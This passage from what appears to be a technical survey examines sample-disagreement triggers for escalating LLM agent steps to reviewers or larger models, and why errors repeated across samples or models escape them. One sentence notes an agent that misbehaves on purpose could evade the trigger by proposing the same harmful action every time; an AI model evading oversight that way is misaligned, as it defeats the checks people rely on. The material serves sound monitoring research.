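This calculation treats the alarms as independent. If one difficult run produces several false alarms and another produces none, the average is still one per run, but the trigger interrupts fewer runs. It is therefore better to set the threshold from whole runs:

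1. Collect successful runs of the length the agent will have in use.
2. Record the highest disagreement score at any step of each run.
3. Set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of the runs, such as 5%, has a highest score above it.

Longer runs are more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm because each step can trigger one. If false alarms are independent across steps, a threshold that interrupts 5% of error-free 10-step runs would interrupt about 23% of error-free 50-step runs.

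Ten samples may not allow a strict enough threshold. If more than 5% of successful runs contain a step where all ten proposals differ, even a trigger that fires only at maximum disagreement would interrupt too many runs. This could easily happen when a step has many acceptable actions. The designer then has to improve the grouping or check fewer steps.

Whole runs are also necessary for estimating the risk of failure. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the run a 25% chance of success. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. When they tested two models on household tasks, successes at different steps tended to occur together, so multiplying underestimated the agents' reliability. The argument applies to any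 score for single steps, including disagreement.

### Lower thresholds for irreversible actions

Two actions with the same chance of being wrong can need different treatment. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. With a perfect reviewer and a review cost of 8 units, as in the section on thresholds, Chow's rule gives these limits for some invented losses:

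| Action | Loss if wrong | Escalate if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 4 | never worth escalating |
| Email a customer | 100 | 8% |
| Delete the only copy of a database | 8,000 | 0.1% |

A mistaken file read does too little harm to justify a review. Agreement among ten samples might justify sending the email, since only 5% of the unanimous answers in the invented calibration data were wrong. It can't justify the deletion, because showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take thousands of labelled cases. An action like that should need approval whether or not the samples agree.

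Checking only irreversible actions also reduces false alarms and computation. If three of the 50 steps are irreversible, a 2% false-alarm rate per check interrupts about 6% of error-free runs, compared with 64% when all 50 steps are checked. The system generates 77 actions instead of 500.

This approach can miss earlier mistakes because all the samples at a step share the same history. If the agent opened the wrong customer's record at step 5, all ten proposals at step 40 may address the email to that customer, and the trigger will not fire. The reviewer or a separate program should therefore compare the recipient with the original request. An agent that misbehaves on purpose could also evade the trigger by proposing the same harmful action every time.

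### Deferring uncertain steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, April 2026) describes an agent that passes single steps to a larger model. A small model first reasons about the situation, then chooses an action from a list. If its uncertainty about the action is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The small model then handles the next step.

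The uncertainty measure is the perplexity of the small model's chosen action. It is calculated from token probabilities without extra samples, so the main results don't test a disagreement trigger. The team used 100 practice runs to set a threshold that gives an average of five calls to the large model per run. This threshold controls spending but doesn't limit the error rate.

The table shows results with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and MiniGrid is a maze with a key and a locked door. The costs are for 400 ALFWorld runs.

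| System | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Random steps to the large model | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Uncertain steps to the large model | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the combined system did at least as well as GPT-5.2 alone for 36% of the cost, and called it about 15% as often. On MiniGrid, the combined system scored four points lower than GPT-5.2 alone. Random deferral achieved about 70% of the improvement on ALFWorld, so most of the gain came from using the large model at all rather than from choosing the right steps. The remaining 3.8 points could partly be chance, because each success rate has a margin of error of about four points. But deferring based on perplexity beat random deferral in every combination of models and tasks.

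Piatrashyn and colleagues tested disagreement in a preliminary experiment. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 of the small model's steps as useful or not, and the researchers measured how well several signals predicted the labels. Semantic entropy over sampled actions had an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.684 for perplexity and 0.710 for the average entropy of the token probabilities. A disagreement trigger would therefore probably work in this design without token probabilities, but slightly less well and with more compute.

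Two other findings should also apply when the trigger is disagreement. On ALFWorld, the small model usually became uncertain late in a run, often after it had gone wrong, so the large model had to recover from earlier mistakes. The system also made only 3.6 of the planned five calls per run. The practice runs used the small model alone, whereas in the test the large model's actions changed the situations that followed. A designer should recalibrate the threshold with escalation switched on.

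### Which intervention to use

Lin and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in an agent's work and match each with responses:

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The request has several readings | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The model's information is out of date | Look it up or defer to someone else |
| Tools and surroundings | Two search results conflict | Repeat the query or check another source |
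| Earlier errors | The agent misread a file ten steps ago | Go back or make a new plan |
| Other agents | Several agents repeat the same mistake | Weigh their claims or keep dissenting views |

Disagreement among proposals for the next action mainly reflects the first two. Samples can agree on the wrong action when they are all based on the same outdated search result or the same earlier mistake.

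Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found a stronger effect of run length. On ALFWorld, one divided by the number of steps separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, probably because failing agents continue until they reach the step limit. Neither study tested disagreement, but a team that uses it as a trigger should still check that it predicts failure better than a step counter does.

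Li, Duan and colleagues (October 2026) measured what interventions achieve in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 completed runs by two open-weight models on three benchmarks and restarted each run from every step except the last with one of four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, an action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

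On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a classifier using 14 uncertainty measures detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. The individual measures were poor predictors of where to intervene. For advice based on past failures, the most dependable kind of help, the median rank correlation between a step's uncertainty and the benefit of helping there was at most 0.15. The best step for one kind of help also poorly predicted the best step for another.

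Help could also ruin runs that would have succeeded. Help at a random step lowered the average score of successful AppWorld runs by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that drop must be due to chance, since a successful run restarted halfway can fail even without help. To limit the harm, Li and colleagues trained a program on the measured outcomes to predict the benefit of helping at each step. They set its threshold from the highest prediction in each successful run, much like the procedure above, aiming to disturb no more than 5% to 30% of those runs. This method raised scores by 7.8 points on average, 2.9 more than the best of five earlier methods. One of the five, ReDAct's trigger, raised AppWorld scores by half a point or less when it was used to choose steps in completed runs.

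Li and colleagues left out sampling-based measures because of the extra computation they need, so their study doesn't show whether disagreement would identify the steps where help is useful. The risk of disrupting successful runs still applies, because it comes from the help itself, whatever signal prompted it. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) presents a method that also learns from restarted runs, in this case to choose whether to act, gather evidence, ask the user or escalate to a person.

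Training such a program takes many restarted runs for every new agent and task. The team can test an ordinary trigger with fewer runs by restarting some at the step where the trigger fired, half with help and half without, and comparing how many succeed. The restarts without help show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Asking the user

An agent may be unsure because the request is incomplete or because the next action is hard to choose. Matsnev had agents report separate numbers for these two kinds of doubt at every step. If doubt about the request reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent had to ask the user. He tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks. Half of the tasks lacked a detail, such as a color or the object to move.

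Separating the two numbers worked better than using a single confidence score. On household tasks, the average F1 score was 73% higher than with the simplest single-score method. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests it caught. The scores were still modest, averaging 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks, whereas an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67. Across all the benchmarks, the agents' success rate was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method. The extra reporting may have distracted them, though a gap that small could be chance.

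Matsnev's method relies on the model's own report and doesn't sample, but there is some evidence that disagreement rises when requests are incomplete. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average similarity of the arguments was 0.52 for ambiguous tasks and 0.72 for the others. *CLAIM* (2026) groups the outputs of several models by meaning and uses their disagreement to decide when to ask for clarification. A system with one model can separate the two kinds of doubt by using the test from the section on human reviewers, in which it specifies one reading of the request and samples again. If the actions agree within each reading but differ between readings, the missing detail is the likely cause of the disagreement.

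Even then, the agent may not need to ask a question. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should act if at least one action is acceptable under every reading of the request. For example, if a group choosing an apartment hasn't said whether price matters more than commuting time, the agent needn't ask when the same apartment is best either way. The agent should ask only if each reading has an acceptable action but no action suits them all. If the requirements can't all be met, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

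The team tested this rule on 4,320 allocation, scheduling, apartment and matching problems with exact solutions. In half of them, the agent had enough information to act. Those problems accounted for 303 of GPT-6-Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551. GPT-6-Astra failed to act on 14% of the problems where it should have acted, but made errors on fewer than 1% of those where it needed to ask or propose a change.

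A plain disagreement trigger could lead to the same mistake. Suppose apartments 1 and 2 are acceptable under one reading, and 2 and 3 under the other. If ten samples choose apartment 1 three times, apartment 2 five times and apartment 3 twice, the entropy is 1.03 nats, higher than the 0.90 for the sotorasib question. But apartment 2 suits both readings, so the agent can choose it without asking. The system should check each proposed action against each reading before it asks for clarification.

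Clearer instructions also reduced the errors. With the original prompt, GPT-6-Astra made both decisions correctly on 76.7% of 540 pairs of problems, each with one case for acting and one for intervening. This rose to 98.3% when the prompt specified exactly what each type of response had to contain. Claude-5-Sonnet and Gemini-3.1-Pro also improved. Rewriting the prompt takes far less compute than sampling at every step, so a designer should try it before adding a trigger for clarification requests.

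## Errors that every sample repeats

When all the samples agree, no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases because it depends only on how the samples are grouped by meaning. Drawing more samples exposes an error only if the model sometimes gives another answer. With a hundred samples, many correct answers would also have an occasional sample that differs, so a single different answer would be poor evidence of an error.

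### How detectors perform on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues measured how common these errors are and how well existing methods detect them. They used their 16-answer definition to count self-consistent errors on science exam questions and trivia in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

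A disagreement trigger therefore misses a growing share of errors as models get larger. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors and a larger one makes 50, and each repeats 30 of its errors in every sample. The most a trigger could catch falls from 70% of the errors to 40%.

Tan and colleagues tested detection on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed correct answers with either self-consistent errors or varying errors, but not both. The table shows the AUROC of each signal, averaged over the four models and two datasets.

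| Signal | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own judgment of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means that the errors tended to have lower entropy than the correct answers. This happened because the self-consistent errors were selected for having matching samples, while some of the correct answers had samples that differed.

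An ordinary test mixes both kinds of error, and its AUROC is the average of the two values, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. If the two kinds were equally common, semantic entropy would score 0.67. If the values in the table held for the models in the 2024 *Nature* study, that study's average AUROC of 0.79 would correspond to about one in five errors being self-consistent.

In the last method in the table, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer once. A second probe predicts from this model's hidden states whether the answer is wrong, and the system takes a weighted average of this prediction and the first probe's. When the team trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83.

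Tan and colleagues chose this design because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But some of the gain probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from another family raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845. Adding a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family raised it to 0.869, and adding a 70-billion-parameter model from another family raised it to 0.879.

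### Why the samples agree on a wrong answer

Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as causes of these repeated errors, but they didn't test either. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower explanation, that the model has a stable preference for one wrong answer to each question.

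One study used public data in which GPT-4.1 answered the same questions in several runs of 50 samples each. For each question, it set one run aside and estimated from the others how often the model gave each answer. It then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement, looking only at runs in which the most common answer was wrong. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers. For five open-weight models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

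Uneven answer probabilities are therefore enough to explain most of the agreement on wrong answers. On AIME, the rest may have arisen because GPT-4.1's answer probabilities changed between runs. Students in a graduate course submitted those runs separately and did not record the exact model version.

### Training that narrows the answers

Post-training can make the probabilities more lopsided. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten samples from Qwen3-14B at temperature 1 for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. One grouping method placed all ten answers in a single group on 40% of the questions, and a second, based on numerical representations of meaning, did so on 79%. Both figures include correct answers, so neither is an error rate.

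They may also overstate the agreement. The first method merges answers that share enough two-character sequences, so it would group "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" with "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D". On a subset of 200 questions, it put all the answers in one group 28.5% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for two-way entailment. The answers were also limited to 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 cut the single-group rate from 32% to 8%.

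However, the finer grouping didn't make entropy useful for detecting wrong answers. On those 200 questions, semantic entropy with two-way entailment had an AUROC of about 0.51. It split right answers into more groups about as much as it did wrong ones. On all 790 questions, entropy based on the character method had an AUROC of 0.55, and the average entropy of the token probabilities, which needs only one answer, had an AUROC of 0.60.

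Taking more samples lowered the single-group rate only slightly, from 46% with three samples to 42% with five and 40% with seven or ten. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the rate only partly, from 62% to 38% in a test with 50 questions.

Liu compared models before and after the later stages of training to find the cause. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers usually then train it on example answers, and later on pairs of answers where people or another model preferred one. The table shows single-group rates on the same 200 questions, measured with the character method.

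| Starting model | Base | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not public | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The large effect appeared only in Qwen. Two other instruction-trained models, from the Llama and Mistral families, had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. Liu attributes the effect to preference training, but the evidence for that step is thin, since the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is only a change from three questions to eight. Qwen's developers haven't released the intermediate version that would settle the question for Qwen. Some of Qwen's drop in variety may also be in wording rather than meaning, because the character method counts differently worded answers as different. The experiment shows that the effect depends heavily on how a model is trained, so a designer can't assume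 a model has it just because it had preference training.

Preference training rewards agreement among samples only indirectly, by favoring one answer over another. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Saha and colleagues, who found that this kind of reinforcement learning narrows the range of reasoning steps a model explores, though they looked only at correct reasoning.

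Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own samples would be riskier, because it would strengthen a wrong majority as readily as a right one. The trigger can catch a wrong answer that appears in six of ten samples, but not once training has raised that to all ten, even though the model is no more accurate than before. A team that trains a model this way should therefore retest its disagreement signal afterwards.

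### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can also repeat an error on a question that it answers correctly when the prompt is slightly different. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in three steps:

1. Ask a question in a plain format and collect six answers, one greedy and five sampled. If all six are right, count the model as knowing the answer.
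2. Ask again with a harmless change to the prompt, such as an introduction in the voice of a child with a school project, and check whether the greedy answer is now wrong.
3. Measure how certain the model is of the wrong answer.

*HACK*, a later paper from the same group, used more natural prompts. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt.

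Simhi and colleagues then chose the certainty cut-off that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Across their three measures of certainty, 9% to 43% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer counted as certain. With semantic entropy, the share was 11% to 31% for Mistral and three instruction-trained models. A trigger with the same cut-off would escalate the other 69% to 89%. The researchers also found that an abstention rule based on how much the samples varied missed more of these errors than rules based on token probability did. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was no better than the 9-billion-parameter one.

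*HACK* tested whether the models had the knowledge by adjusting their hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the idea that the correct answer was available inside the model, although the adjustment did not correct most of the errors.

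Sampling from several wordings of the question, as described in the section on measuring disagreement, is a promising defense against this kind of error. Samples from both prompts would include polar bear as well as Arctic fox, so a trigger that compared them would escalate. The confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict, but under semantic entropy any two sets of prompts shared only 13% to 27% of them, so most appeared with some prompts and not others.

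Other mistakes recur even when the prompt is reworded. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested how often models repeat known, clinician-checked medical mistakes when the same situation is described in different ways. The more self-consistent models did this more often, even after accounting for their medical knowledge. Within a single model, though, self-consistency on a medical concept did not predict where the mistakes recurred. A developer choosing between two models therefore can't assume the more consistent one is safer.

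### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi tested how reasoning affects errors using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Each model answered every problem eight times in both modes. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one wouldn't have isolated the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in size and training as well.

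Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, this is

C = Σ n(a)(n(a) - 1) / (n(n - 1)).

For example, if five wrong samples give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. The table shows the average for the two model sizes.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
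| MATH-500 | open | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| AIME | open | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| AMC | open | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond | four options | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | ten options | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons across model sizes and benchmarks. The two modes get different problems wrong, which could have distorted the result, so Althoubi also compared them only on problems where each mode produced at least two errors. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

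Wrong answers also match more often in multiple-choice tests, partly because the models favor particular wrong options. If they picked among the wrong options at random, two wrong answers would match a third of the time on GPQA-Diamond and a ninth of the time on MMLU-Pro, but the observed rates are far higher. Some of this preference may be for an option's position rather than its content. Althoubi cites tests by Ding in which shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer on GPQA-Diamond from 50% to 29%. Ding also found that when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on such a question, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

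Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Switching reasoning off to make disagreement more informative would add many more errors than the trigger could be expected to catch.

### Errors that vary more as reasoning lengthens

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Althoubi's. They split a model's error into two parts:

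error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if the average answer is correct but individual answers occasionally differ from it.

In one version of the calculation, each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. Bias² is the squared distance between the average list and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between each answer and the average list. The table shows both for four invented questions whose correct answer is A, along with Althoubi's measure and the chance that a trigger would detect any disagreement.

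| How often the model gives each answer | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two wrong answers match | Chance that ten samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1 | 65% |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 99.8% |
| B, C and D a third each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | almost 100% |
| B 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also split each question's answers at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. On SWE-bench,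 where agents fix bugs in real software, runs with more actions showed the same pattern. These results are the basis for the earlier advice to compare whole runs of an agent when that is safe.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, the consistency of their errors stayed level or fell as size increased, though the trend was noisy and Llama 3 didn't follow it.

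The samples a trigger compares would probably vary less than these figures suggest. For the science and general-knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues drew three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. Some of the variance therefore comes from changing the prompt, whereas an ordinary trigger keeps the prompt fixed.

The researchers also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers therefore removes most of the random error but leaves the error that the samples share.

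### How the findings fit together

Althoubi looked only at wrong answers, whereas the error-incoherence measured by Hägele and colleagues also counts switches between right and wrong answers. In the second row of the table above, the model alternates between the right answer and one wrong answer. Its wrong answers always match, but half of its error is variance, and ten samples would almost certainly disagree. Even if reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, disagreement between samples can therefore still trigger escalation, as long as the model sometimes gives the right answer.

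The two studies also varied reasoning differently. Althoubi switched it on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning in models already using it. A model's errors could become more concentrated when it starts to reason and still be more scattered on the problems that take it longest.

Difficulty explains much of the remaining difference. Tan and colleagues, Liu and the *HACK* team used short factual questions, which a model can consistently get wrong without any intermediate steps. In long calculations and agent tasks, random choices have more chances to change the outcome. A trigger should therefore be able to catch more errors on long tasks than on short factual questions, but it may also raise more false alarms because more correct answers may vary between samples.

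Two trends make the trigger less useful as models improve. In Tan and colleagues' results, larger models mainly made fewer of the errors that vary between samples. Models that decline to answer when unsure also remove cases the trigger would have caught, leaving the confident errors. The trend towards harder and longer tasks makes the trigger more useful. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the net effect in current systems is unknown.

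### What share of errors a trigger can catch

The table gives rough estimates of the share of wrong and right answers each rule withheld in several settings from earlier sections, calculated from the reported accuracy and coverage. For the last two rows, the figure is an upper limit, based on how often the samples for a wrong answer all fell into one group.

| Setting | Rule for withholding | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
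|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Gemma 3 1B (Pishehvar and colleagues) | Highest 56% by entropy | 77% | 20% |
| Medical images, GPT-4o (Wienholt and colleagues) | Entropy above 0.3 | 77% | 30% |
| Short facts, four models from 2025 (Kalai and colleagues) | Two answers inconsistent | 33–68% | 8–27% |
| Questions across several documents, four agents (Mehta) | Any disagreement in three runs | 38–74% | 33–39% |
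| Ambiguous questions (*From Tokens to Semantics*) | Any disagreement | at most 61% | – |
| Financial summaries (*From Tokens to Semantics*) | Any disagreement | at most 1% | – |

Both columns matter because a rule that withheld answers at random would withhold equal shares of right and wrong ones. The rule came close to this with the Gemini 3 Pro agent, withholding 38% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones. On short facts, it withheld 68% of the wrong answers from three of the models but only 33% from Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined to answer many questions.

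The range is too wide for a designer to rely on a figure from another system. The designer can instead count how many of the wrong answers in the calibration set have unanimous samples. In the invented data, 10 of 90 errors are unanimous, so the trigger would miss about 11% of errors at its strictest useful setting, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 19%. This count is more informative than the quick check Liu suggests, which treats disagreement as unreliable if more than 5% of questions produce a single group of answers. Liu's check would rule out most accurate models, since their samples ought to agree on easy questions.

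## Checks that do not depend on disagreement

In the invented calibration set, 10 of the 200 unanimous answers were wrong. To catch such errors, a system needs information other than whether the samples agree. Four kinds of check can supply it:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models make | At least one more answer per question |
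| Token-level confidence | Answers that nearly varied | Errors the model is almost certain to repeat | Very little, if the provider supplies the probabilities |
| Documents or tests | Claims that a source contradicts, code that fails | Anything the source or test doesn't cover | A search or a test run |
| Random audit | Any kind of error a reviewer can recognize | Most individual errors, because reviewers see few answers | Reviewers' time |

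### A second model

A second model may be more useful when the first one seems sure, yet some systems consult it only when the first seems unsure. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers whose samples varied least, wrong answers differed from the other models' answers significantly more than right ones did. This gap was smaller where the samples varied more.

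Two samples from each of the five models predicted errors better than ten from one model. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on questions that combine facts from several documents, and by 0.13 on German-to-English translation. The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. When the system answered 80% of those questions, its accuracy was lower with the mixed samples (73.0%) than with one model's samples (75.0%). Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers, but misconceptions that all five models share would have a similar effect.

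### How often two models make the same error

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the 71-model collection, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time in the 349-model collection, compared with 13%.

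More accurate models shared more of their errors. According to the regression for the smaller collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, that rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. In the larger collection, a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

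A more accurate second model can still be the better choice, because it is wrong less often. For example, if it fails on 40% of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 74% of those failures, it repeats about 30% of the first model's errors. A weaker model that fails on 70% of those questions, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its failures, repeats 42%.

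*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports more pessimistic benchmark results. The researchers gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or authoritative sources will improve reliability but consensus won't.

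The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, even though it gave the weakest model (score 0.577) the same weight as the best. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group collectively knows the answers. But on four-option questions, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so that figure is no evidence of knowledge.

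Escalation is also easier for a panel of models than voting, because the models only have to disagree when an answer is wrong. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. A system that answered only when all 15 agreed would have made at most five errors in about 100 answers, whereas Gemini alone was wrong 9.5% of the time. The system would have escalated two-thirds of the questions.

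The number of models in a panel overstates how much evidence their agreement provides. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k - 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of these errors are debatable.

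*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors in that panel had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

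### Why open questions may differ

Different counting methods explain part of the gap between these results and the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found on open questions. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues included all of the first model's self-consistent errors, even on questions the second model got right, and counted a match only if the second model repeated the error in every sample. If the second model got 30% of these questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer as the first in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be at most 18%.

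The multiple-choice format probably accounts for some of the rest. Wrong answers to a four-option question often match by chance, whereas an open question about a date has hundreds of possible wrong answers. Question writers also choose wrong options that look plausible, so several models can pick the same one.

A shared preference for certain answer letters could also raise agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shuffled the options of 48 science questions, and GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across all orders on only 56% of them. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that letter preference was the largest pattern across 24 models after overall skill, but this pattern depended on one very small model. Among stronger models, tempting content is therefore a more likely cause of shared errors than letter preference.

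In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match, to correct for tempting options. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still failed together more often than this estimate predicted. The excess averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It was about half as large for pairs whose writing had the least in common, as measured by how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. A designer could use this measure to shortlist a second model, though Tieman and Markou didn't test whether doing so improves a system.

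Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 competition mathematics problems with open answers. It happened on 3.0% of the four-option questions in GPQA and 14.3% of the ten-option questions in MMLU-Pro. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro rate to the ten options forcing wrong answers to coincide, but wrong answers should coincide more often with four options. The panel's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 46%, surprisingly low for such strong models, so a grading fault may have contributed.

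Models' errors can also coincide on questions without answer options. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly. All the models pulled their estimates towards about a million. After the researchers removed that trend, the average errors of two models on the same questions still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. None of the 4,928 mixtures of models they tried did significantly better than the best single model. A disagreement trigger could still catch some of these errors, because two estimates can both be far too high and still differ.

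The measured correlation is even higher for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure exaggerates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Three forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

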